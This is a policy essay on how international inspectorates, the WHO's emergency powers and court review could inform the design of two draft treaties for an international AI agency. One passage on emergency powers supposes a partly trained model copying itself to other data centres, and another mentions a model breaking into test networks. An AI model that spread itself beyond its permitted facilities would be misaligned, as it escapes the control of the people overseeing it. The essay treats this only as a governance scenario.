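The Security Council gave much stronger powers to the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which it created after the 1991 Gulf War to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM could go almost anywhere in Iraq without consent. It destroyed large stocks of chemical weapons and helped expose a biological weapons programme that Iraq had denied.

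UNSCOM had few staff of its own, however. Governments lent it experts and kept paying them, and the United States flew spy planes on its behalf. To learn how Iraq was hiding weapons, UNSCOM teams began intercepting the radio traffic of Iraqi security units and relied on national intelligence services to decode it. Those units also protected Saddam Hussein, so the recordings could help an enemy find him as well as help inspectors find hidden missiles.

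In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had gone further and hidden eavesdropping equipment in UNSCOM's system of remote cameras, without telling UNSCOM. The inspectors had already withdrawn from Iraq in December 1998, shortly before the United States and Britain bombed the country for four days, citing a report by UNSCOM's chairman that Iraq was not cooperating. UNSCOM never returned. Iraq had obstructed inspectors long before the spying became public, so the intelligence links can't explain the whole breakdown, but they gave Iraq's complaint of espionage a basis in fact.

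Its successor, UNMOVIC, hired its inspectors as UN employees and paid them out of Iraqi oil revenue. UNMOVIC's head, Hans Blix, accepted tips from intelligence services but refused to give them information in return. His inspectors made hundreds of visits from November 2002 and found no stockpiles of banned weapons. Searches after the American-led invasion of 2003 confirmed that they were right. The reform seems to have fixed the main problem with the inspectors, but it couldn't stop governments from acting on their own judgement.

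A ban on all outside intelligence would have been a mistake, because the Iraqi government moved documents and equipment out of the back of a building while UNSCOM inspectors waited at the front. The one-way rule preserved most of the benefit of outside information while removing most of the opportunity for spying.

### The dispute over the state-level concept

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors had checked declared nuclear material at a site where Iraq was also running part of a secret weapons programme. This experience later led the agency to assess each country as a whole, an approach it called the state-level concept. Its analysts work out how a particular state could plausibly acquire material for a bomb, and inspectors concentrate on those routes. The analysts use satellite pictures, trade records, scientific papers and intelligence from member states.

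The older approach applied much the same inspection schedule to every facility of a given type. This looked fair, but it sent inspectors most often to countries with large nuclear industries, such as Japan and Canada, whether or not anyone had reason to suspect them.

From 2012, Russia led the objections to the state-level concept, with support from countries including Iran, Brazil and Argentina. Critics feared that the secretariat would treat identical plants differently for political reasons, and that rival governments would feed it false intelligence. They also complained that the secretariat had changed how safeguards worked without the board's explicit approval.

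The secretariat answered with two long reports, in 2013 and 2014. It said that the concept created no new legal rights, and it promised to use only objective factors to distinguish between states and to check outside information before relying on it. The dispute died down after members took note of these assurances. The board gained a clearer account of the method, but it still can't see all the intelligence behind a given inspection, so it has to trust, in part, that the secretariat has checked it.

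Some evidence suggests that the agency keeps that promise. In 2003 it received documents that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. The American and British governments had treated them as evidence of a weapons programme. The IAEA found that they were forgeries, and that one letter carried the name of a minister who had left office more than a decade before its date. An inspectorate controlled by the governments that wanted a war might have looked less closely or kept the result to itself.

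### Iran's complaints, 2025–2026

The investigation of Iran also relied on outside information. In 2018 Israeli agents stole an archive of Iranian nuclear documents, which helped direct IAEA inspectors to places Iran had not declared. The inspectors took their own samples and found traces of uranium. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) attributes the September 2026 referral to Iran's failure to cooperate with that investigation. Iran calls the Israeli material fabricated, but the uranium traces are evidence regardless of where the tip came from.

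The accusations of abuse became far more serious in June 2025. The board found Iran in non-compliance on June 12, and Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, according to Geo News' *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral* (2026). Iranian officials accused the director-general, Rafael Grossi, of preparing the ground for the attack. They also accused the agency of giving Israel the names of nuclear scientists, citing documents that Iran said it had captured from Israel, but published no proof that outsiders could check.

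Grossi replied that his report contained little that was new, and that nobody could seriously believe it had caused the war. Israel had certainly prepared the operation long before the vote. He also complained about leaks. Two weeks before the attack, the agency reported conclusive evidence that Iran had collected and analysed confidential agency documents.

Confidential information can leak without espionage. The International Atomic Energy Agency's regular reports on Iran are restricted to governments, yet news agencies usually have them within hours. Once a report has gone from the secretariat to dozens of governments, a confidentiality rule that binds only inspectors offers little protection.

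The attack also showed that evidence can be misread when one body passes it to another. Days after the bombing began, Grossi said that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a nuclear weapon. Iran's foreign ministry answered that he had said so too late. The board had found that Iran breached its duty to declare nuclear material, which is different from building a bomb, but many people outside the agency did not make that distinction. An AI agency could reduce this danger by requiring each report to state prominently what the inspectors had not found.

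Inspections largely collapsed after the attack. Iran suspended cooperation in late June 2025 under a new law, citing the agency's failure to condemn the strikes, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). Grossi had said that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities, but had not condemned Israel or the United States by name. If he had blamed particular members, he would have made the kind of judgement that belongs to others in the chain. But Iran could reasonably ask why the board itself had condemned only one side.

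In September 2025 Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on a way to resume inspections, and inspectors visited some undamaged sites. Iran cancelled the arrangement after the board's resolution that November. A second war began on February 28, 2026, followed by a preliminary deal between the United States and Iran. Grossi said in June that the deal required access for inspectors, but The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran* reports that Tehran meant to keep key sites closed until a final agreement. By September the agency had been unable to verify Iran's nuclear programme for more than a year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA's Grossi*.

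Neither side has moved much since. In October Grossi told the Security Council that access was Iran's legal obligation, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reports that Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran for the disruption confused the victim with the aggressor.

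The Security Council, which is responsible for enforcement, has done little because Russia and China can veto new sanctions. Older UN sanctions on Iran had already returned in September 2025 through a procedure that avoided the veto. The 2015 nuclear deal let a participant restore them unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Russia and China dispute that the restoration was valid.

None of this proves that the agency was biased, and the board had solid grounds for a finding on undeclared material. But the separation of powers inside the IAEA did not protect Iran from states that chose to judge and enforce on their own, and it could not keep inspections going once Iran believed they might help its enemies.

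### From establishing facts to naming perpetrators

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) deliberately gave up part of this separation in 2018. Until then, its fact-finding mission in Syria established whether someone had used chemical weapons, but not who. A joint body with the UN named perpetrators from 2015 until Russia vetoed its renewal in November 2017.

In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to let the secretariat identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Russia objected that only the Security Council could assign that task. Supporters replied that the treaty required the organisation to address violations, and that inspectors were of limited use if they could identify a nerve agent but weren't allowed to say who had dropped it.

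The new investigation team has blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks and the Islamic State group for another. It names a perpetrator when it has reasonable grounds to believe that party was responsible, a lower standard than a criminal court would use. The secretariat can't punish anyone. The member states kept that power, and they suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021.

The change was a response to paralysis, and the team was willing to blame both the government and one of its enemies, which is evidence against the charge that it served one side. The organisation still lost some trust. In 2019 leaked documents revealed that former inspectors disagreed with its report on an attack in Douma, but the director-general stood by the report. The 2018 decision did not cause this dispute, which concerned the fact-finding mission rather than the new team. But disputes about evidence matter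 more once the same secretariat also assigns blame. A rule requiring each report to include inspectors' dissenting views would let governments weigh them without a leak.

### The European Commission as investigator and judge

The European Commission combines inspection, judgement and enforcement more fully than the OPCW does. In competition cases it searches a company's offices, decides whether the company broke the law and imposes a fine of up to 10% of its annual worldwide turnover. Critics have long argued that officials who spend years building a case can't judge it fairly.

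The EU still lets the Commission both investigate competition cases and decide them, but it has added protections. The Commission must send the company a written statement of its objections and let it see the file, including most evidence that helps the defence. The company can reply in writing and at a hearing. A hearing officer from outside the competition department runs the hearing and settles disputes about access to documents. A committee of national authorities gives an opinion on the draft decision. The commissioners then adopt the decision together, and the company can challenge it in court.

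After an EU court annulled three of its merger bans within five months in 2002, the European Commission added some protections. It appointed a chief competition economist and began using panels of officials new to a case to test the investigators' conclusions. The process still has defects. For example, the commissioners who adopt a decision have usually not attended the hearing.

Competition cases often take years, so an AI agency could not follow the whole procedure when issuing urgent orders, but it could use the panel of fresh officials. Three staff members who had not monitored the training run could read the evidence within a day and attach their opinion to the order. They would be a weaker check than an outside body because they would share an employer with the investigators, but they would add very little delay.

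### The AI drafts

The two AI drafts divide these tasks differently from the IAEA.

| Task | IAEA | ISIA draft | Coalition draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering an inspection of a suspected site | The secretariat, with the state's agreement; the board can demand access | The council, by majority | The council, by consensus |
| Gathering evidence | The agency's inspectors | The agency's inspectors | Member states, coordinated by the technical body |
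| Finding a violation | The board | The council | The council |
| Choosing the response | The board for nuclear assistance; the Security Council for sanctions | The council | The council |
| Reviewing the use of force | The Security Council | The council | The council |

In the ISIA draft, the council does everything in the table except gather the evidence. After finding a violation, it can call for sanctions or recommend a military strike, and it later reviews whether any strike was justified. It would then be judging its own advice, and its members would find it awkward to conclude they had been wrong.

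The inspectors work for a separate secretariat, so the council can't simply write the evidence it wants. But the council appoints the secretariat's head and can recall them. The council also doesn't need the Security Council's approval to take away a state's chips, so its own fairness matters much more. A modest fix would be to have the conference of all members, or a panel it elects, review protective actions. The draft in If Anyone Builds It already requires the council to report its reviews to the conference, but doesn't let the conference change the result.

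The separation is weaker still within the secretariat. The same staff who monitor a training run can judge its results worrying and pause it. Both drafts also require operators to switch off AI hardware whenever the agency considers its verification methods inadequate. The IAEA can likewise act against a state because it cannot verify compliance, but its board makes that decision, after giving the state a chance to respond. Under the AI drafts, a company could lose the use of its data centre because inspectors decided that their own tools were inadequate.

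The Coalition draft connects inspection to national power much more closely. Member states inspect and monitor with their own capabilities, including their intelligence services. The United States and China supply auditors for research organisations considered high-risk. These two governments also receive all the technical body's data, form the council that judges violations, and have the means to carry out strikes. The draft would make official an arrangement similar to UNSCOM's intelligence links, which were an embarrassment that officials tried to hide.

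There is a serious argument for letting the United States and China use their own inspectors, as in the nuclear arms treaties. Neither would trust a neutral inspectorate to tell it whether the other was secretly building a superintelligence. This arrangement works between two powers that inspect each other on equal terms, but under the Coalition draft a third country would be open to both powers' inspectors and receive nothing comparable in return.

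The data would also have military uses. Every member must give the agency a register of its large chip clusters, including their locations, and update it at least every 90 days. Scher and colleagues write that concentrating chips in fewer places makes them easier to watch and, if necessary, to disable, which they see as a deterrent to cheating. A government that had followed Iran's experience might see the register as a list of targets and leave a data centre off it.

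Secret evidence could make an unfair judgement hard to contest. Scher and colleagues suggest that the agency's research division might adapt the intelligence services' rule that nobody may pass on shared information without permission from the service that supplied it. They acknowledge that this can keep information even from oversight bodies. The rule protects sources, but an accused state could face a finding based on evidence it could neither see nor answer. The council could at least refuse to find a violation on such evidence alone, and use it only as a reason to send inspectors to collect their own.

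The duty to share data could also be much narrower. The technical body could give the United States and China everything it collected at each other's facilities, because they need it to trust the agreement. About facilities in other countries, it could give them only its conclusions and the evidence of any suspected violation. Both would still have their own satellites and spies, and they could request a challenge inspection if they doubted a conclusion. They would give up routine access to the secrets of companies in countries such as South Korea and France, which they don't need for verifying each other's compliance.

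## Emergency powers of agency heads

An agency acts more slowly when its work is divided among separate bodies, and some dangers require a quick response. If monitoring shows that a partly trained model has begun copying itself to other data centres, the staff will know hours before the council can meet, and council members may need another day to get instructions from their governments. Treaties therefore sometimes let the head of an agency act without prior approval and account for the decision afterwards.

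Drafters can limit an agency head's emergency powers in at least seven ways. The treaty can require that certain facts exist and that she get advice from outside experts before she acts, and that she publish her reasons when she does. It can make the measure expire after a set time unless another body confirms it, and ban her from re-issuing it once it lapses. It can also provide for a review after the episode is over. These limits depend on each other. For example, without a ban on re-issue, a 30-day limit may only require her to sign a new order every month.

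### How the WHO declares an emergency

The director-general of the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, can declare an international emergency alone, which makes the WHO's record the most useful one for this section. The power comes from the International Health Regulations (IHR), which bind nearly every country. Members last revised them in the World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024).

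The director-general can declare an emergency when an extraordinary event threatens other states through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated international response. The director-general must consult the country where the outbreak is happening. If they can't agree within 48 hours on whether it is an emergency, the director-general asks an Emergency Committee for its views and then decides.

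The director-general picks the committee's members from a roster of experts, and at least one member should be nominated by the affected country. That country can present its case but can't have the meeting postponed. The committee advises on whether an emergency exists, whether it has ended and how countries should respond. The director-general makes the final decision on all three.

A declaration has fewer legal consequences than its name suggests. The director-general issues temporary recommendations, such as screening travellers or isolating patients, but the regulations define these as "non-binding advice". They lapse after three months unless the director-general extends them. A declaration also lets the WHO share information that the affected country gave it in confidence. Under the amended rules, the WHO must then help countries get vaccines and other supplies. The economic effects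 can be much larger than the legal ones, because other governments often respond with travel bans that the WHO did not recommend.

### From SARS to Ebola

The present system grew out of an emergency that the WHO handled without clear authority. In 2002 and 2003, SARS, a new form of pneumonia, infected 8,096 people and killed 774. The rules then in force let the WHO publish only information that the affected state had approved. In April 2003, the WHO under Gro Harlem Brundtland nevertheless advised travellers to postpone trips to Hong Kong and China's Guangdong province, without involving the governments concerned (Kreuder-Sonnen, 2019, *International authority and the emergency problematique*). It later extended the advice to ten areas, including some in Canada. It also publicly criticised China for withholding information that the old rules did not require China to share.

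Strictly speaking, the WHO acted outside its mandate, though few people would have wanted Brundtland to wait for a new treaty. The WHO's members seem to have agreed. In May 2003 their assembly asked the director-general to keep using unofficial reports and to alert other countries when necessary, and in 2005 they added the power to declare emergencies to the regulations.

The first declaration, over the H1N1 influenza of 2009, went much less smoothly. In June that year director-general Margaret Chan also announced a pandemic, which activated contracts under which some governments had promised to buy vaccine. The disease was milder than many had feared, and France, which had ordered 94 million doses, vaccinated fewer than six million people. Critics asked whether drug companies had influenced the decision. The WHO could not easily answer, because it had kept the committee members' names secret,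 saying it wanted to protect them from outside pressure. The list it published in August 2010 included several members who had declared links to industry.

In 2011, an outside review led by Harvey Fineberg, an American health-policy scholar, found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the decisions, but it criticised the secrecy and the WHO's handling of conflicts of interest. It also criticised the definition of a pandemic, which was based on the virus's spread and not its severity. By then, two years of suspicion had done damage that earlier disclosure might have prevented.

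The WHO was too slow to act on Ebola in West Africa. It learned of the outbreak in March 2014 but declared an emergency only in August, after more than 900 people had died. The accusations that it overreacted in 2009 may have made it more reluctant to declare one, although budget cuts and weak reporting from the region also contributed to the delay.

The committee's advice has sometimes delayed a declaration too. In January 2020 the members disagreed about COVID-19, and director-general Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus waited a week for a second meeting before declaring an emergency. In July 2022 nine members opposed declaring an emergency over mpox and six supported it. Tedros declared one anyway, the first time a director-general had done so against the majority of the committee. Both sides had a case, because mpox had by then reached about 75 countries but had killed few people outside Africa.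 The WHO published the arguments on each side, which let governments judge his decision, and that is probably the best an advisory committee can offer when experts disagree.

The 2024 amendments took effect in September 2025 for most countries, but not for the United States, which rejected them while leaving the WHO. They require the director-general to send all states the committee's views, the names of its members and the evidence supporting any recommendations, and then to publish this information. This addresses the main complaint from 2009. The amendments also add a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", for a communicable disease that meets four conditions. Two of these are that the disease is overwhelming health systems in several states and causing serious social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.

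In May 2026, WHO Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency under the new rules over Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. According to WHO (2026), this was the first time a director-general had declared one before convening the emergency committee. He cited the need for urgent action and had consulted both countries' health ministers.

The regulations are unclear about whether he could do this. If the affected countries agree, the regulations require the director-general to seek the committee's views on recommendations, which suggests that the declaration can come first. But the same article lists the committee's advice among the things he must consider before deciding. The ambiguity made little practical difference, because the committee met two days later and agreed with him, as China Daily (2026) reported. An agency head can evidently get a second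 opinion from experts and still act quickly.

The time limits have been less effective. Each set of recommendations lasts three months, and none may continue beyond the second annual assembly after the declaration. For polio, which the WHO declared an emergency in May 2014, that assembly took place in May 2015. Yet the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Public Health Emergency Status* records that the committee held its 45th meeting in May 2026 and the director-general extended the recommendations again. Perhaps each revised set counts as new, but then the outer limit would have no effect. Few governments object, because polio is still a danger and the advice doesn't bind them. An AI agency's orders would be binding from the first day, so a loophole like this would matter far more.

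### When emergency powers become permanent

Christian Kreuder-Sonnen, a political scientist, argues that international bodies gain authority suddenly during crises as well as gradually. In a crisis, an organisation takes over others' functions or overrides the rights of those it governs, and defends this as necessary. Afterwards, those who gained from the new power try to keep it and those who lost try to end it. He calls the result a ratchet if the power becomes permanent and a rollback if the organisation has to accept new limits.

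E-International Relations' *International Organizations’ Emergency Powers* summarises his explanation that the side with the more believable argument about proportionality tends to win. He thinks it matters less who makes the argument than whether events make it credible. Supporters of the power do better if the crisis still seems severe and the measures have visibly worked. Opponents do better if the measures intrude on widely recognised individual rights.

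| Emergency power | Conditions afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Security Council orders all states to pass laws against terrorist financing, 2001 | Terrorism still seemed a grave threat, and the order limited states rather than individuals | Ratchet: the Council issued similar orders in 2004, 2014 and 2017 |
| The Security Council blacklists terrorism suspects | Public alarm had faded by the time of the main dispute, and suspects faced severe sanctions without a legal remedy | Rollback: the Council added protections step by step |
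| The WHO's SARS travel advice, 2003 | Human transmission stopped within months | Ratchet: the 2005 regulations |
| The WHO's influenza measures, 2009 | The disease proved milder than feared | Rollback: new restrictions on the WHO |
| European lenders impose spending cuts on indebted euro countries, from 2010 | Creditor governments wanted to keep the system, and the EU's court upheld the rescue fund | Ratchet: the fund became permanent |

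The two Security Council cases are Kreuder-Sonnen's best evidence. The United States and most other permanent members wanted to keep both powers but had to accept limits on the blacklists, so the wishes of powerful states can't explain the difference. The euro case fits the theory less well. The lenders' conditions were about as intrusive as economic measures get, affecting pensions, wages and health care, yet the system lasted. Kreuder-Sonnen attributes this mostly to the power of the creditor states and the court's deference. With so few cases, it is hard to tell how much weight each condition in the theory deserves.

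He also gives reasons to expect ratchets more often than rollbacks. An organisation rarely takes emergency powers unless its strongest members at least tolerate it, and those members can later block reform. Rules requiring unanimity or a large majority also protect existing arrangements, including powers that nobody formally granted. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen, in *WHO decides on the exception*, describe an "emergency trap", in which having emergency powers makes it easier and more tempting for an organisation to treat the next problem as an emergency.

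An automatic time limit on an emergency measure is valuable mainly because supporters then have to win a vote to keep the measure, whereas without a limit opponents would have to win a vote to end it.

Kreuder-Sonnen's conditions also suggest that an AI agency would struggle to defend even a justified measure. People could see that SARS had stopped spreading, but an agency that prevents a dangerous training run has no disaster to point to, and critics can say that the danger never existed. Research bans would probably meet more resistance than limits on computation, because bans restrict what individual scientists may study and publish.

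### Article 122 of the EU treaty

The EU gives its main economic emergency power to its member governments collectively. Under Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Council of ministers can take measures suited to the economic situation, especially if energy or other products run short. It can also give financial help to a member state in severe difficulty because of a disaster or other exceptional event. The Council decides by its usual double majority, without a vote in the European Parliament, whose consent most EU laws need.

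Under the article, the Council can act only on a proposal from the Commission, so neither institution can take an emergency measure alone. Many emergency clauses lack this check. Requiring both institutions makes the procedure slower than a decision by one official, though in 2022 the Council agreed on gas-saving rules within about a week of the Commission's proposal.

The Council used Article 122 repeatedly that year, after Russia cut gas supplies to Europe. One of its measures, a cap on gas prices, had an unusually precise trigger. The main European price had to exceed €180 per megawatt-hour for three working days, and be at least €35 above a world reference price on the same days. Prices never met these conditions, and the cap lapsed in January 2025 after one extension. An AI agency could write similar triggers for some dangers, such as a model that breaks into a specified set of test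 networks without help, but not for dangers that nobody has thought to test for.

In other respects Article 122 is weaker than the WHO's rules. The phrase "economic situation" is broad, and the article sets no time limit. The Council usually adds an end date but can extend it, as it did with the gas-saving rules in 2023. Governments have also used the article to respond to slower-moving problems, including by creating €150 billion in defence loans in 2025 and freezing Russian state assets. The Parliament supported the loans but sued the Council for leaving it out. Its complaint shows how an emergency procedure can become a convenient way to bypass a body that would otherwise have a say.

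### The 30-day clause in the AI drafts

Both AI drafts let the director-general immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the size at which a chip cluster must be in a monitored facility, and the boundaries of restricted research. Each change lasts 30 days and then needs the council's approval.

The change must be "time-sensitive", and inaction must pose "a security risk". Neither draft specifies how serious or likely the risk must be, or whose security counts. Since both preambles describe superintelligence as a threat to everyone alive, a director-general could argue that the second condition is always met. The WHO's trigger also leaves room for judgement, but it at least requires an extraordinary event.

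Unlike a state that takes protective action, the director-general has no duty to give reasons, and she need not show evidence or consult anyone outside the agency. The clause also does not require her to publish the change before it takes effect, so a scientist could break a new research ban without knowing it existed.

Suppose a laboratory is halfway through a training run of 5×10^21 FLOP, which is small enough to need no report or approval. If the director-general, acting alone, lowered the ban's threshold from 10^24 to 10^21 FLOP, the run would immediately violate it. The laboratory would risk more than a fine or a cancelled project, because both drafts presume that unauthorised training above the limits aims at superintelligence, and states may use force to stop attempts to build it.

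Nothing bars the director-general from reissuing a measure that has lapsed. Under the ISIA draft, she could lose the vote on day 30 and adopt a nearly identical threshold on day 31. The council could recall her, but that takes two-thirds of the votes. If all 15 members voted, nine could oppose the measure and still be one vote short of removing her. The council's general duty of oversight might let a majority order her to stop, but the draft doesn't say so. Under the Coalition draft, either the United States or China could veto the second measure as soon as she adopted it.

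The clause also treats tightening and loosening alike, which seems to be its most serious flaw. A mistaken tightening would delay a company by a month, but the effects of loosening the limit by mistake might be impossible to undo. For example, a director-general could raise the training limit from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP by arguing that a friendly company needs a stronger model to defend against a dangerous system that a rogue state is about to build. About 39,000 H100 chips could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in 30 days at the speed Scher and colleagues assume, and the model would still exist after the higher limit lapsed.

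Even for measures that tighten the rules, 30 days suits some better than others. A new training limit can take effect within minutes. But if the director-general halved the permitted size of an unmonitored cluster, university laboratories might have to move their chips, and both drafts require 14 days' notice of a planned transfer. Unless the agency treated these as emergency transfers, the owners would spend nearly half of the 30 days waiting and might have to move everything back soon afterwards.

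The drafts differ most in the confirmation vote. In the If Anyone Builds It draft, a majority of the members present and voting can confirm a change, so a tightening could stay in force despite American or Chinese opposition. In the Coalition draft, the United States and China must both approve the change, and either can veto it before the 30 days are up. This weakens the emergency power in the countries where an emergency is most likely to begin.

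In both drafts, a confirmed change has no end date, so a measure that the council accepted in the alarm of the first month would become an ordinary rule. In the Coalition draft, undoing it would need consensus, so either country could keep it in force against the other's wishes. According to Kreuder-Sonnen, this kind of rule turns emergency powers into permanent ones.

A few additional provisions would close most of these gaps. The periods below are guesses, and negotiators would have to adjust them.

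| Gap | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Vague trigger | "The Director-General may act only if specific evidence shows that an activity within the present limits is likely to cause grave international harm before the council can decide." |
| No reasons | "She shall publish the change before it takes effect. Within 24 hours she shall send all Parties her evidence and explain why a milder measure would not suffice." |
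| No outside advice | "Within 72 hours, a panel of scientists elected by the Parties shall publish its opinion, including any dissents." |
| Re-issue | "If a measure lapses or the council rejects it, she may not adopt one with similar effect for 180 days, unless the panel certifies that important new evidence has emerged." |
| Loosening | "She may not use this power to relax a limit, except to withdraw her own emergency measure." |
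| Confirmation, ISIA draft | "A measure continues after 30 days only if a majority of all council members approve it." |
| Confirmation, Coalition draft | "A member that vetoes a measure within 30 days shall give all Parties its reasons in writing." |
| Permanent effect | "The council's approval lasts 90 days. A permanent change requires a separate proposal under the ordinary procedure." |
| Presumption of hostile aim | "Exceeding an emergency limit does not by itself justify protective action until the council has confirmed that limit." |
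| No later review | "Within six months, a reviewer independent of the Director-General shall report to all Parties on how she used the power." |

Some of these provisions have drawbacks. Evidence of a dangerous capability might help someone reproduce it, so the version sent to all parties would have to leave out technical details. The panel would need members with security clearance who could meet at short notice, and governments might disagree about whom to trust. The WHO's experience in 2026 suggests that the 72-hour deadline is realistic, though a new AI capability might be less familiar than Ebola was.

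The ban on loosening would occasionally block a sensible exception, such as one for a model that could help contain an ongoing attack. The ISIA council can approve such exceptions by a two-thirds vote, and it seems reasonable to make the director-general wait for that vote. The same limits would have to cover her open-ended power to pause a whole class of training runs, or she could use that power to avoid them.

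## Review by courts

An independent reviewer who reports six months after an emergency can embarrass a director-general, but only a court could cancel her order. Few international organisations are subject to review by a court, because most have no court that outsiders can use and immunity keeps national courts from hearing cases against them.

Immunity has a good purpose. Without it, a judge in Washington or Beijing could stop an AI agency's inspectors from entering a local company's data centre, and governments could use their courts to control an organisation that is supposed to serve all its members. But it may also leave people harmed by the organisation with nowhere to seek a remedy.

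### Immunity in practice

In October 2010, cholera broke out in Haiti near a UN base that housed peacekeepers from Nepal, where the disease was common. Sewage from the base had reached a tributary of the Artibonite River, from which tens of thousands of people took their water. The plaintiffs' brief in *LaVenture et al v United Nations* cites estimates of 10,000 deaths and close to a million illnesses.

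The convention that gives the UN its immunity also requires it to provide "appropriate modes of settlement" for private claims. Lawyers for 5,000 victims asked the UN for redress in 2011, but its legal office rejected the claims in 2013 as "not receivable" (Mueller 2016, *UN accountability and "international jurisdiction"*).

Victims then sued in New York and lost. The Second Circuit's *Georges v. United Nations* (2016) holds that the UN keeps its immunity even if it offers no way to settle claims, because the convention's only exception is when the UN expressly waives immunity. The victims argued that the UN had broken the convention and so forfeited its protection. The judges didn't decide whether the UN had broken it, because individuals could not raise the point unless a state objected, and none had. The US government had asked the judges to dismiss the case.

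Philip Alston, a UN human rights expert, called the UN's position "morally unconscionable, legally indefensible and politically self-defeating". Letters Blogatory's *Case of the Day* (2016) disagrees with Alston about the law but agrees that the UN ought to provide some remedy. The UN apologised in December 2016 and announced a $400 million plan for Haiti, but governments contributed only a small part of the money. In a second lawsuit, victims argued that the UN had waived immunity by repeatedly accepting liability for harm done by peacekeepers. The appeals court rejected that argument too.

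The European Court of Human Rights' *Stichting Mothers of Srebrenica and Others v. the Netherlands* (2013) goes further. Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslims in 1995 after overrunning a "safe area" that Dutch peacekeepers were meant to protect. The court agreed that the victims' relatives had no other way to bring a claim against the UN, but it still upheld the UN's immunity. It reasoned that if national courts could rule on military operations ordered by the Security Council, individual states could interfere with the UN's central task of keeping the peace. An AI agency's lawyers would surely make the same argument against national courts reviewing its decision to halt a dangerous training run.

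The relatives had some success against the Netherlands itself. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court held the state liable for 10% of the damages over the deaths of about 350 men whom the peacekeepers had sent out of their compound. The families succeeded because they could sue the Dutch government in its own courts. A South Korean company that blamed American inspectors would find this much harder, since foreign states also have immunity for official acts.

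A court can uphold an agency's immunity even when the host government opposes it. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Court Rejects Trump Administration's Immunity Statement in UNRWA Case* describes a suit against UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, over the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. The Biden administration supported the agency's immunity and the Trump administration opposed it, but the judge gave little weight to either position and dismissed the case. An appeal was pending in January 2026, according to Holtzman Vogel's *Tov v UNRWA Amicus Brief* (2026).

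The US Supreme Court has narrowed immunity for some organisations in a case against the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank that lends to private companies. The IFC had financed a coal-fired power plant in Gujarat, India, on condition that the plant met environmental standards. Local residents said that the IFC had failed to enforce those standards and that the plant had damaged their health and livelihoods. According to SCOTUSblog's *Jam v. International Finance Corp* (2019), the justices held by seven votes to one that international organisations have only the immunity that foreign governments have in American courts. Those governments can be sued over some commercial activities.

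The residents still lost when the case returned to the lower courts. The D.C. Circuit held in *Budha Ismail Jam, et al. v. International Finance Corporation* (2021) that the exception covers only suits whose core is conduct in the United States. The IFC had approved the loan in Washington, but the plant had done the damage in India. In April 2022, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a second time.

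The 2019 ruling would help an AI developer even less. Ordering a company to stop training is regulation, not commerce, so the exception for commercial activity probably wouldn't apply. An organisation's charter can also set a different level of immunity, as Justia's *Jam v. International Finance Corp* (2019) notes. Drafters could therefore give the agency full immunity or withhold it for certain claims, and they shouldn't expect national judges to settle the matter.

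### Advisory opinions from the International Court of Justice

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, decides disputes between states. Nobody can sue an international organisation there, but the ICJ can give advisory opinions on legal questions, including whether an organisation has exceeded its powers.

The UN General Assembly and Security Council can ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on any legal question. A specialised agency such as the WHO needs the General Assembly's authorisation, and its question must arise within the scope of its activities, according to the United Nations' *Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996* (1996). States, companies and individuals can't ask for one.

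The best example of such review dates from 1960. The treaty for a new UN shipping organisation required its Maritime Safety Committee to include at least eight of "the largest ship-owning nations". Liberia ranked third in registered tonnage and Panama eighth, but the organisation's assembly elected neither. The established shipping powers argued that foreigners owned those fleets and had registered them there for convenience. The ICJ held, by nine votes to five, that registered tonnage determined which nations were the largest and that the assembly had not formed the committee lawfully. The organisation accepted the opinion and elected a new committee that included both countries.

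An AI treaty that reserved council seats for the countries with the most computing power could provoke the same argument, because American companies own many data centres abroad.

In the 1996 case, the WHO's members asked the International Court of Justice whether a state would break international law by using nuclear weapons in war, given the effects on health and the environment. The court refused to answer, by eleven votes to three, because the question was outside the WHO's powers. The court's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996* (1996) explains that the UN has general powers, while bodies like the WHO have powers only in their own sectors. The WHO could deal with the medical consequences of a nuclear attack, but these would be the same whether or not the attack was legal. By this reasoning, an AI agency could assess what a model can do but could not decide every legal question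 about how armies use it.

Advisory opinions do not normally bind anyone, but a treaty can make them binding, as the convention on the UN's immunity does for disputes between the UN and a member state. Getting an opinion requested is harder. The assembly in the shipping case was willing to refer its own decision to the court, but a council majority knowingly abusing its power would have no reason to do so. An AI treaty could oblige the council to request an opinion whenever a quarter of the member states demanded one.

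The 1944 treaty on civil aviation goes further by letting either side appeal to the ICJ when the aviation organisation's council rules on a dispute between states. In 2020 the court rejected appeals that four Arab states had filed two years earlier in their dispute with Qatar over closed airspace. Both AI drafts could add such a right without creating a new court, but it would not help a company whose government chose not to appeal.

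### An annulment action in the European Union

The EU offers the strongest model, because firms and individuals can ask its courts to cancel a decision. Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows challenges only to decisions that have legal effects, so a company can usually challenge a fine or a ban but not a speech or a preliminary report. The company normally has two months to sue in the General Court, and either side can appeal the ruling to the Court of Justice on points of law.

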